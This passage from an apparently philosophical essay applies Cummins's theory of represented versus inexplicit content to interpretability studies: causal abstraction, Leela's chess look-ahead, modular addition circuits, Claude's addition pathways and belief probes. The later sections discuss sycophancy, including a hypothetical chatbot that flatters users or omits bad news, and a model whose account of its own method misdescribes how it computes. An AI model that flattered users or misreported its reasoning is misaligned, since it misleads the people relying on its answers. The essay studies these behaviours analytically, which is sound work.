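Causal abstraction is similar to Cummins's Tower Bridge but stricter. His formula for the adding machine required an interpretation to match inputs with outputs. Causal abstraction also requires a match at the intermediate steps, and the match must hold when someone interferes with them. If a network has passed this test for the three-step algorithm, there is good reason to say it represents the results of the first two steps. The network performs the comparison in the third step, but it need not represent the rule for doing so.

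In large networks, researchers seldom know in advance which units to group together. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe a common solution, distributed alignment search. This method trains a reversible function that recodes a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers between runs, reverses the recoding and lets the network continue. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer predicted by the algorithm being tested.

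The recoding gets us from the items the network computes with to the items that have content. It also brings back the problem of direct interpretation, because researchers may credit the network with work that the recoding does. Egan complains more generally that "mappings are cheap" and that Cummins's picture requires only a mapping.

Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows how little the recoding has to do. Imagine a second machine for the matching task. One of its parts, D1, registers whether the first pair matches. Another part, D2, gets the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output just copies D2. No part registers whether the second pair matches. But someone can work that out by comparing D1 with D2:

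| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | Are D1 and D2 the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 1 | 1 | yes |
| matches | differs | 1 | 0 | no |
| differs | matches | 0 | 0 | yes |
| differs | differs | 0 | 1 | no |

The last column is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches. If an interpreter recodes the machine's state by replacing D2 with this comparison, the machine becomes the three-step algorithm, and the translation is correct for interventions too. Asking whether the machine really contains the content "the second pair matches" is much like asking whether an adder that multiplies powers of two is really multiplying. In both cases the interpreter has consulted the machine every time, so she hasn't cheated in the crudest way, but she, rather than the machine, made the comparison.

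Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with no limits on the recoding, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some pattern of activations that would lead to each possible output. Roughly, the first means that a powerful enough recoding can recover the whole input from any layer and compute whatever the algorithm needs, and the second means that it can then find activations that produce the required answer. The small matching network does not satisfy the first assumption, because it treats 0, 0 and 1, 1 alike. Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks come close to satisfying it, and show that newly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy it if one ignores rounding.

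Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that could not do the task at all, which the theorem does not cover. One task was a larger version of the matching problem, with four inputs that were each a list of four numbers. With a complex enough recoding, the algorithm that checks both pairs scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights. The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm for this task determines the order of the names and then chooses one. The language models tested had between 31 million and 410 million weights and biases. Only the two larger sizes had learned the task after full training, but with a complex recoding the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly.

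An untrained model can't choose the answer, so it would be absurd to say that it represents the order of the names because it uses that order to choose. The skill must come from the recoding. When the researchers allowed only linear recodings, the scores followed the model's own progress in training much more closely. That is a practical reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admitted that they could not turn it into a principle. Networks may encode some content in non-linear ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map would miss such content, while a more complex map can supply content that the network lacks.

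Geiger and colleagues also recognise that permissive mappings can lead to too many claims about representation. They recommend looking at how well a mapping generalises and predicts. If a mapping fitted to some cases correctly predicts what a network will do in new ones, it has probably captured something about the network. One of Sutter's experiments supports this advice. Scores were low when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in the sentences used to fit the recoding, which suggests that the recoding had partly memorised the names.

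Generalization is a useful test, but it doesn't fully solve Cummins's problem. In the main experiments, the complex recodings worked on new examples of the same kind, even for networks with random weights, so a test has to use examples that are different enough. The recoding of D1 and D2 is correct for every possible input, so no new example could count against it. Rejecting it would require saying that the machine itself must make the comparison, which is the requirement of directness that Cummins could not define.

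### Content that shows in the connections

One way to study the weights directly is to compare many networks. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, with one output unit for each of the ten digits. Lässig shuffled these units and asked whether anyone could tell which unit stood for which digit from the connections alone, without running the network.

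The method measures the similarity between output units by comparing the weights on their incoming connections. Two units might have similar weights because their digits look somewhat alike, as 4 and 9 do. Lässig calculated the similarity of every pair of output units in five networks with known labels, and averaged the results to make a reference table. For each of ten further networks, a computer then tried all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the ten digits to the units and chose the one that best fitted the table.

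| Training | Units correctly identified |
|---|---|
| none | 12 per cent |
| standard | 38 per cent |
| with dropout | 100 per cent |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training, in this case 20 per cent of them, so that the network can't rely on any single one. The two trained groups recognized digits almost equally well, so how much of the content can be decoded from the connections depends little on how well the network performs. In a second experiment, a decoder used the first layer's connections to estimate how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. This time standard training gave the better result, with an R² of 0.844 against 0.695 for dropout, and Lässig did not know why.

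One objection is that the reference table is an interpretation supplied from outside. Lässig replied that the method discovers a structure already in the networks, since it also works across networks with different numbers of hidden units. Lässig is right that the networks share a pattern, since a reference table could not otherwise give 100 per cent accuracy. But the pattern shows only that a certain unit has the same place among its neighbours as the units for 4 have in other networks. Lässig knew from the networks' training that those units stand for the digit 4, and accepts that the results assume a known context, including the kind of data. With only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because similarity is the same in both directions and so cannot distinguish one unit from the other.

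The result concerns only what a unit stands for when it is active, which is closer to the meaning of a symbol than to a stored fact or an executed rule. Still, it shows that weights can contain evidence of content that someone could find without examining activations.

### More than one format

Language models complicate the search further, because they may hold content in several ways at once. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against looking for a single kind of representation in them, and distinguishes content stored in the weights from the content of the activations that pass through the network. Some of a model's representations are arbitrary labels, such as the tokens that certain methods split text into, while others have a structure that mirrors relations between the things they represent.

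In a transformer, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Components called attention heads compare these vectors using the dot product, which multiplies corresponding numbers and adds the results. For example, the dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 2) is 2 + 2 = 4, while that of (2, 1) and (1, −2) is 2 − 2 = 0. The dot product affects how much information passes from one token's position to another's. Mallory thinks that attention heads are powerful because they allow a model to use information that is only implicit in the relations between its activations. Recurrent networks, an older type, compress the input so far into one vector and have no comparable operation.

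This is similar to Cummins's multiplication example, in which the columns of decimal numerals help only someone with a procedure that uses them. But Mallory draws a stricter conclusion, that a relation between two vectors represents a relation between two things only if some operation in the network uses it. Otherwise, the vectors may be arranged like the things they stand for, but the arrangement represents nothing. In the matching network, the fact that h1 is larger than h2 would fail this condition, although a probe can read it easily. In a transformer, by contrast, a probe that reads one token's vector at a time will miss a relation between two tokens, even if an attention head is using it.

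## Chess and arithmetic in trained networks

Attention heads are also important in the network behind Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a strong chess engine. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights and biases. It takes in a position and assigns a probability to every legal move. Normally, a separate search program uses these probabilities to explore possible continuations, but the network also plays well without it, choosing each move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network only recognizes promising patterns on the board or looks ahead, working out its later moves before choosing the first.

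Cummins distinguished represented from inexplicit content decades earlier, and the researchers who studied this network did not use his terms. Classifying their results and similar results about arithmetic this way is our application of his distinction, not their finding.

### Future moves in Leela

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A player who didn't foresee the rook move would have no reason to give up the knight.

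Leela's network has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about the rook move in the vector for h4. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not. For each puzzle, they made a second position with a small change, such as an extra piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but not the smaller network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

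They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that Leela gives to the right first move. Replacing the layer 10 activations for the third move's destination square, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. That would reduce p from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among squares with no special part in the puzzle averaged only 0.55.

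One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the network uses it. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention values, one for each ordered pair of squares. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, setting the value that links these two squares to 0 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 to 0 had much less effect. A simple probe trained to compare the vectors of pairs of squares identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

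Together these results are good evidence that Leela represents the third move. The content changes from puzzle to puzzle, a probe can decode it, and the choice of the first move depends on it. The vectors have much the same function as the matrix that Cummins's chess machine builds for the position after three moves, although no programmer chose their format.

The opponent's reply is harder to classify, because replacing the activations for its square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggested that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding it may not hurt the network's choice of move, since a sacrifice looks no worse to a player who overlooks the best reply. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes can recover information about the opponent's moves, but interventions gave no conclusive evidence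 that Leela uses it. The network may have this content without exploiting it, or the interventions may miss how the network uses it.

Cruz also found traces of Leela's fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was near the limit of what a probe could detect. The head in layer 12 seems to respond to the same patterns of squares whether they occur in moves one to three or later in the sequence. Another experiment used 609 puzzles in which Leela was evenly divided between two good lines of play. Interfering with the third move of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

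Even so, Cruz could not say whether Leela was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. In Cummins's terms, this question is about the rules Leela executes, not what it represents. A network would represent the rook move whether it worked out the consequences of the knight move or had learned to recognize arrangements of pieces in which a rook on h4 wins.

Some of the rules that Leela executes concern how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that follow a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. In puzzles that continued after the third move, they stopped the heads for the piece that had just moved from carrying information out of its new square. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. The heads therefore probably help Leela work out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

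A head that passes information along knight moves executes the rule for knights, but it doesn't necessarily represent that rule. The input supplies part of the rule, because the code for each square includes a list of the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The list doesn't specify which type, so the network had to learn which of those squares a knight can reach.

Leela also has content that depends on the form of its input. The code labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's, not as White or Black, and turns the board so that the player's side is always in the same place. The network therefore does not have to learn or represent that what works for White also works for Black in the corresponding position.

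### A preference for safe moves

A tendency that affects every game is a better candidate for inexplicit content than a particular future move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found such a tendency in Leela. They passed the activations after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after some intermediate layer, but the network finally chose another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", including only those in which Leela gave each of its later winning moves a probability above 50 per cent once the right first move had been played for it.

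Leela was looking ahead in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, Leela gave the right move a probability of 5.8 per cent. This fell to 1.0 per cent when the researchers set the single attention value linking the third move's square to the first's to 0, so the original 5.8 per cent came largely from looking ahead. But 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one.

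Sandmann and colleagues attributed the change to a learned preference for safety in the late layers. To measure it, they borrowed formulas from an older chess program that score features of a position, such as how safe the king is. If c is one of these scores, the preference for c at layer ℓ is

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) Δc_m,

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and Δc_m is the amount by which m would change the score. Suppose that there are two legal moves, one that makes the king safer by 20 points and one that makes it less safe by 30. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 14 − 9 = 5. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the preference rises to 18 − 3 = 15. In Leela, the late layers generally gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and less to attacking the opponent's.

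The researchers then changed the activations to weaken this preference. The best setting gave less weight to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the unmodified Leela had failed, but failed 129 that it had solved. Changes in random directions had much less effect, so the preference for safety is probably a main cause of the forgetting.

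This experiment does not show that the network represents the preference. Sandmann and colleagues calculated which change in the activations would most alter the preference in the output. Such a direction exists in almost any network whose output depends smoothly on its activations, even if no state in the network has the content that safe moves are better. The preference is a statistic about the moves, which they computed with formulas from another program. They acknowledge that they do not know how the network represents safety, or exactly how it implements the preference.

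Leela may well represent how safe the king is. Representing that is different from representing that safe moves are better, just as CHESS could token the score of every move without tokening the goal of bringing out its queen. Leela still solved 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles just before its last step, in which it processes each square's vector separately. The weights used in that step could simply raise the output for quiet moves. A preference for safe moves would count as represented if someone found a state that varied with how much safety mattered in a position, and showed that the late layers used it.

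The preference is more than a regularity in Leela's play because it can be wrong. Leela learns from games against itself, and training brings the network's probabilities closer to the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of the search effort went to the right move. So the late layers were wrong by the standard used in training. A natural description of their inexplicit content is "the quiet move is better here", which is usually true in ordinary games and false in these puzzles. Cummins's version of CHESS had a similar fault when it applied a scoring rule for the middle game to the opening.

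An opponent's description of Leela's style would depend on whether she played the network alone or the complete engine. Given enough time to search, the complete engine finds the right move in forgotten puzzles, although the network's last layer makes it search longer. Someone who played only the complete engine might never notice that the network is too cautious.

### Adding on a circle

Nobody has described everything that Leela's network does. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came much closer to a full description of a small transformer that does only modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Their network had to find the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769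 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. Several later papers start from their account of what the network learned.

The network codes a number a as a point on a circle, using the two values

cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p),

where p is the modulus and k is a whole number, called the frequency, that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to p go round the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, the points are those on a clock face, 30° apart. The number 9 is at 270°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The number 5 is at 150°, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of 0.5. To add them, the network relies on two identities from trigonometry:

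cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is where 2 is on the clock. The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point:

| Possible answer | Angle from the point | Score |
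|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 5 | 90° | 0 |
| 8 | 180° | −1 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would hardly separate the right answer from its neighbours. At k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer wrong by 1 would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by 1 would score about −2.

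The network represents the two inputs, since each has its own code that the later steps use. It also represents the sum. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions in the activations of its 512 hidden units closely follow the cosine and sine of the sum's angle, with two directions for each frequency. Keeping only these directions slightly improved the network's performance, while removing them made it perform worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also describes the method as representing numbers as rotations and combining them.

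The network doesn't need to represent that the numbers start again at 0 after 112. To add 9 and 5 modulo 12, a conventional program might compute 14, find that it is not less than 12, and subtract 12. On the circle, 14 has no separate code, because 14 × 30° = 420°, which has the same cosine and sine as 60°, the angle for 2. The wrap-around is inexplicit in the form of the codes, much as multiplication by ten is inexplicit in the columns of decimal numerals. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) points out that the frequencies depend on the modulus. If the codes were 36° apart instead of 30°, adding the angles would give remainders after division by 10.

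On Cummins's 1996 account, a structure represents whatever it is isomorphic to. All the codes together form a circle with the same structure as modular addition, so someone could reply that the circle does represent the wrap-around. But when the network adds two numbers, it activates only the codes for those two. The complete circle exists only in the weights, so the reply succeeds only if the weights are themselves a representation, as O'Brien and Opie hold.

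The network executes the identities as rules, but no activation has the content that the cosine of a sum equals a certain difference of products. The weights make the network combine sines and cosines only roughly as the identities require. At frequency 14, the two products in the first identity had coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6, although the identity requires them to be equal and opposite. This discrepancy is an error only in relation to the rule that training led the network towards.

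Nobody could have discovered these rules from the network's answers to the training examples. Early in training, it got those right by memorizing them but failed on most other pairs, rather like Evans's speaker with a separate state for each sentence. The circular method developed gradually while the answers to the training examples stayed the same. Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two methods, "Clock" and "Pizza", which both use circular codes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), they also showed that a network can use several methods in parallel. Networks can therefore represent the same numbers in similar codes and still execute different rules.

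### 36 + 59 in a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied ordinary addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a second model that approximates Haiku using 30 million features, components that are each active for a fairly recognizable kind of input. They traced how the features influenced one another to form hypotheses about Haiku, and tested these hypotheses by changing Haiku's activations.

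When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two pathways at once, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit:

| Pathway | What is being added | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | a number near 57 | a number near 36 and one near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 9 | a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The model combines the two results and answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

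The features in the last column represent the sum's approximate size and its last digit, but nothing needs to represent the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The feature for 6 and 9 only has to register that numbers with these endings are being added, and its connections to later features then produce the 5. Together, the feature and its connections work like an instruction to produce 5 if the endings are 6 and 9, without anything needing to represent that instruction. Lindsey and colleagues call the features for combinations "lookup table" features, though the model doesn't need to read a stored table.

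The same feature is active in texts that contain no sum. One cited volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could predict the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that later parts of the model use the feature to determine which endings to add. The intervention did not change the connections that turn 9 and 9 into an 8.

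The model also gets the effect of carrying without a step for it. At school, people learn to write down the 5 of 15 and carry the 1 to the tens column. In the pathways above, no feature represents a carried 1, and the 9 in 95 comes from the estimate of the sum's size. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate had been 89 instead of 92, the nearest one would have been 85. The method therefore works only if the estimate is within five of the right answer, and no feature that the researchers describe represents this condition.

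When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the features for the answer in this conversation too, and found the same two pathways. Their explanation for the mismatch was that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add in a different way. Cummins's account of executed rules gives reason to expect such a mismatch, but the mismatch alone doesn't prove that the rules are unrepresented, since a system may be unable to report even what it represents.

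Studies of other networks give the account some support. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with collections of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. According to *Clustering and Alignment*, Quirke and Barez found that transformers split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams for different digits. Neither finding confirms the particular pathways for 36 + 59.

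Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that even then it captured a small part of what the model does. These limits matter most for claims that the model lacks something. Changing a feature can confirm that the model uses it, but failing to find a feature for carrying is weak evidence that the original model has none, because the second model leaves out part of the original.

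### Errors outside the training range

A network cannot check an assumption that it doesn't represent. If the sorting above is right, a network should sometimes represent the relevant facts correctly and still go wrong outside the range of its training, because it still relies on an inexplicit assumption that is false there.

The forgotten puzzles are the closest these studies come to a test. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions probably never occurred in training. Leela represented the winning continuation in these positions, but its late layers overrode it with a preference that suits ordinary games. This is the predicted kind of error, but the researchers selected the puzzles because the network had failed in this way, so the results don't show how common such errors are in unfamiliar positions. The researchers were also testing whether a network that contains an algorithm will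 act on it, not whether the preference is represented.

Changing the rules of chess would be a better test, and Cruz suggests a rule change for future work. Suppose knights moved three squares and then one to the side, instead of two and then one. A program that stored the rule for knights would need one correction, but Leela's knight heads would presumably go on passing information along the old moves. Software outside the network removes illegal moves from the output, so Leela would not make an illegal knight move, but it might still sacrifice a piece on the basis of a later knight move that is no longer legal.

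For modular addition, the sorting predicts that the wrap-around will continue to work outside the training range. Nanda and colleagues tested their network only on numbers from 0 to 112, and it has no inputs for larger ones. Suppose an engineer added an input for 115 and gave it the code prescribed by the formula. That code is the same as the one for 2, so the network would treat 115 + 112 as 2 + 112 and correctly answer 1. A conventional program that subtracts 113 once whenever a sum reaches 113 would agree with the network on every pair from 0 to 112, but here it would get 227 − 113 = 114, which is wrong.

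Sums without carrying would be the most informative test of the language model. If a person using the school method forgets to carry in 36 + 59, she gets 85, but a poor estimate of the sum's size could produce the same answer. She can't make that mistake in 34 + 55 = 89, where there is nothing to carry, but a poor estimate could still lead to 79 or 99. The estimate has to be within five of the right answer however large the numbers are, so such errors should become more common when the numbers are longer than those that were common in the model's training data. Lindsey and colleagues describe experiments that changed features inside the model but did not compare its mistakes on sums with and without carrying.

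## Attributing beliefs and goals to language models

People talk about language models much as the designer talked about his rival's chess program. If a chatbot calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece, the poet's friends may say that the chatbot wants her approval. On the inheritance theory, this is true only if the model contains a representation with the right content in the right role. On a dispositional or interpretationist view, it is enough that the model behaves, across a wide range of circumstances, as something that wanted her approval would. Cummins's treatment of CHESS suggests that the remark may also identify something in the system that explains its behavior, even though the system wants nothing.

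### A log of attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that researchers need to find a system's attitudes, not just the concepts active in it. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

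Chalmers proposed "thought logging", in which a second system would use facts about a network's structure, weights, activations and surroundings to list the network's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess player's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

A complete log of attitudes would never end, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One remedy Chalmers considered is to log only occurrent attitudes, those active at the time. He expects to find these in a network's activations. Dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

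A log restricted in this way would list the position, the scores and each queen move that CHESS chose, but it would have no entry for getting the queen out early. Chalmers also suggested logging the mechanisms responsible for each attitude, which would help because the log would then show the order in which CHESS considers its pieces next to its choice of a queen move.

Chalmers does not think attitudes require a language of thought, and he allows that a connectionist system could have attitudes without being built around them. He also introduced "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat, which has no beliefs by Cummins's conditions, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Chalmers regards disputes over which states should be called beliefs as partly verbal, but the word affects what people expect. Someone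 who wants a warm room will light a fire if the boiler fails, but the thermostat's goal gives no reason to expect anything similar.

### Standards for belief in a language model

Decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, pointed out that a language model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about money. They proposed looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine the model's output. Such a tag would partly function as a belief box, by showing whether the model accepts a proposition, such as that penguins can fly, or only represents it.

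Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for such a representation. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the tags are mostly right where the model should know the answer | other properties, such as being easy to verify online, may coincide with truth in the test sentences |
| Coherence | the tags respect logic and do not change when someone rephrases a sentence | "most Westerners believe this" may be nearly as coherent as "this is true" |
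| Uniformity | the same representation works for different subjects | the direction for truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | the model uses the tags, as beliefs, in working out what to output | nobody knows the model's overall algorithm |

An earlier test by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why accuracy is not enough. Other researchers had trained probes on sentences without negations, and the probes seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had been detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

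The standard of use is closest to Cummins's condition that a belief must be available as a premise. Researchers can test it by changing the activations that seem to tag a statement as true and then asking the model whether it is true. But that test shows only that the tag affects one kind of answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a better test, in which someone reverses the tag on "umbrellas help keep people dry" and asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper, it was using the statement as a premise.

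None of the four standards corresponds to Cummins's condition that beliefs must be subject to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss how a model's beliefs might change over a conversation, but they chose not to set requirements for this yet. Cummins does not require accuracy, which would be a strange condition on a single belief because beliefs can be false. Accuracy makes more sense as a check on the researcher's method. Uniformity is also partly for the researcher's benefit. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth in a piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. Such a model could still meet Cummins's conditions for many particular beliefs.

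People could not learn what the model wants from a truth tag because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help both a model trying to inform people and one trying to deceive them.

### Three explanations of "it wants approval"

Developers often train chatbots by having people rate their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This training may produce a model that aims at approval, or one that just does the things that used to earn it, so we can't infer from the training alone that the model wants approval. Herrmann and Levinstein criticize a similar inference about truth, that models cannot be tracking what is true because developers train them to predict text. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things.

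Finding a feature related to a goal does not necessarily show that a model explicitly represents that goal. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic identified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers observed that sycophancy looks more like a character trait than a concept, and that a model could be sycophantic without having the concept. The feature might be part of an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but he did not think the results made this clear. Even a model that wanted approval might not have the goal of being sycophantic, since people who flatter others seldom think of it as flattery.

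Cummins's different explanations of the early queen moves suggest how to separate the possibilities. Suppose a chatbot regularly overpraises the poems users send it. None of the explanations that follow is a finding about a real model.

The chatbot may have a represented goal. If so, its activations before it answers include a state that represents the user approving of the answer. The chatbot works out how she would react to different replies and gives one that should get her approval. The state then has the same role as the representation "the light is on" in Ann's desire box.

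Alternatively, the chatbot may execute a rule, because training has strengthened the connections that lead from "the user wrote this poem" to praise. In that case, the chatbot represents who wrote the poem, just as CHESS represents that the game has only begun, but it does not represent the user's approval as a goal.

The praise may instead be a habit that arises only with certain users. In that case, the chatbot replies to each message in a slightly warmer tone than the message itself, but has no special tendency to praise users' work. A user who is thrilled with her poem writes excitedly, gets a warmer reply and writes more excitedly still, until the chatbot is calling the poem a masterpiece. The user may want approval, but this explanation doesn't require the chatbot to want it. Her messages are as much a part of the explanation as the opponent's moves were when good players drew out the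 queen.

These explanations make different predictions:

| | Represented goal | Executed rule | Habit with certain users |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that a probe should find | what would please this user | who wrote the poem | how excited the user is |
| Intervention that should stop the praise | make the chatbot represent her as preferring criticism | make it represent a stranger as the author | make it represent her messages as calm |
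| Reply to a calm poet who hates flattery | criticism | praise | a fairly neutral assessment |
| Summary of someone else's report for an anxious manager | leaves out bad news if that would please him | no distortion | no distortion if his messages are calm |

The probe is the weakest of these tests, because a model trained on many human conversations may well represent who wrote the poem, how excited she is and what would please her, whichever explanation is correct.

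Even a successful intervention on what would please her would not show that the chatbot has a goal. It might be following the rule "if the user likes praise, praise her", which responds to her preferences without aiming for her approval. The report for the manager helps distinguish the two, because that rule doesn't cover leaving out bad news. A large enough collection of rules could still imitate a goal in every setting researchers thought to test. The explanations can also be true together, for instance if a general rule makes the chatbot praise users' work and users' excitement makes the praise more extravagant.

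### Contents a model can report and reason with

Cummins's condition about premises requires a state to do more than affect the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which of a model's representations are available for many purposes. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscience theory that a content becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many processes. They took no position on whether language models have experiences.

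Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how far a pattern of activations disposes a model to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the activations h_ℓ at one position in a text would change the final layer's activations at that position and later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 texts to get a matrix,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t,

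where t is the position of the change and t′ the position of its effect. The lens multiplies a layer's activations by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual output step, which gives every token a score. Averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to say a word from the use that one text happens to make of it. Each token also gets a direction in the activations, so the researchers could remove a word or exchange it for another. Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

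In one test, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on 50 such prompts. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. However, over a wider set of concepts and questions, only 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the most likely one. In the swaps that worked, a single content served as a premise for different conclusions, as Cummins's condition requires.

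Other uses of the same information did not depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a certain length. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not affect where it broke its lines. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from F to S.

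The count that guides the line breaks resembles Stich's subdoxastic states, since it contributes to one narrow task and is unavailable for others until a question requires it. The count is not necessarily inexplicit in Cummins's sense, because the model may represent the length of the line in activations that the lens does not read. In that case, the model represents the content without believing it.

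The lens cannot produce Chalmers's log on its own. It reads single tokens, so a concept without a one-token name may appear in pieces or not at all. It also doesn't show how concepts combine. If it lists "kill" and "humans", we still don't know which proposition the model represents or what attitude the model has towards that proposition.

### A model with a hidden objective

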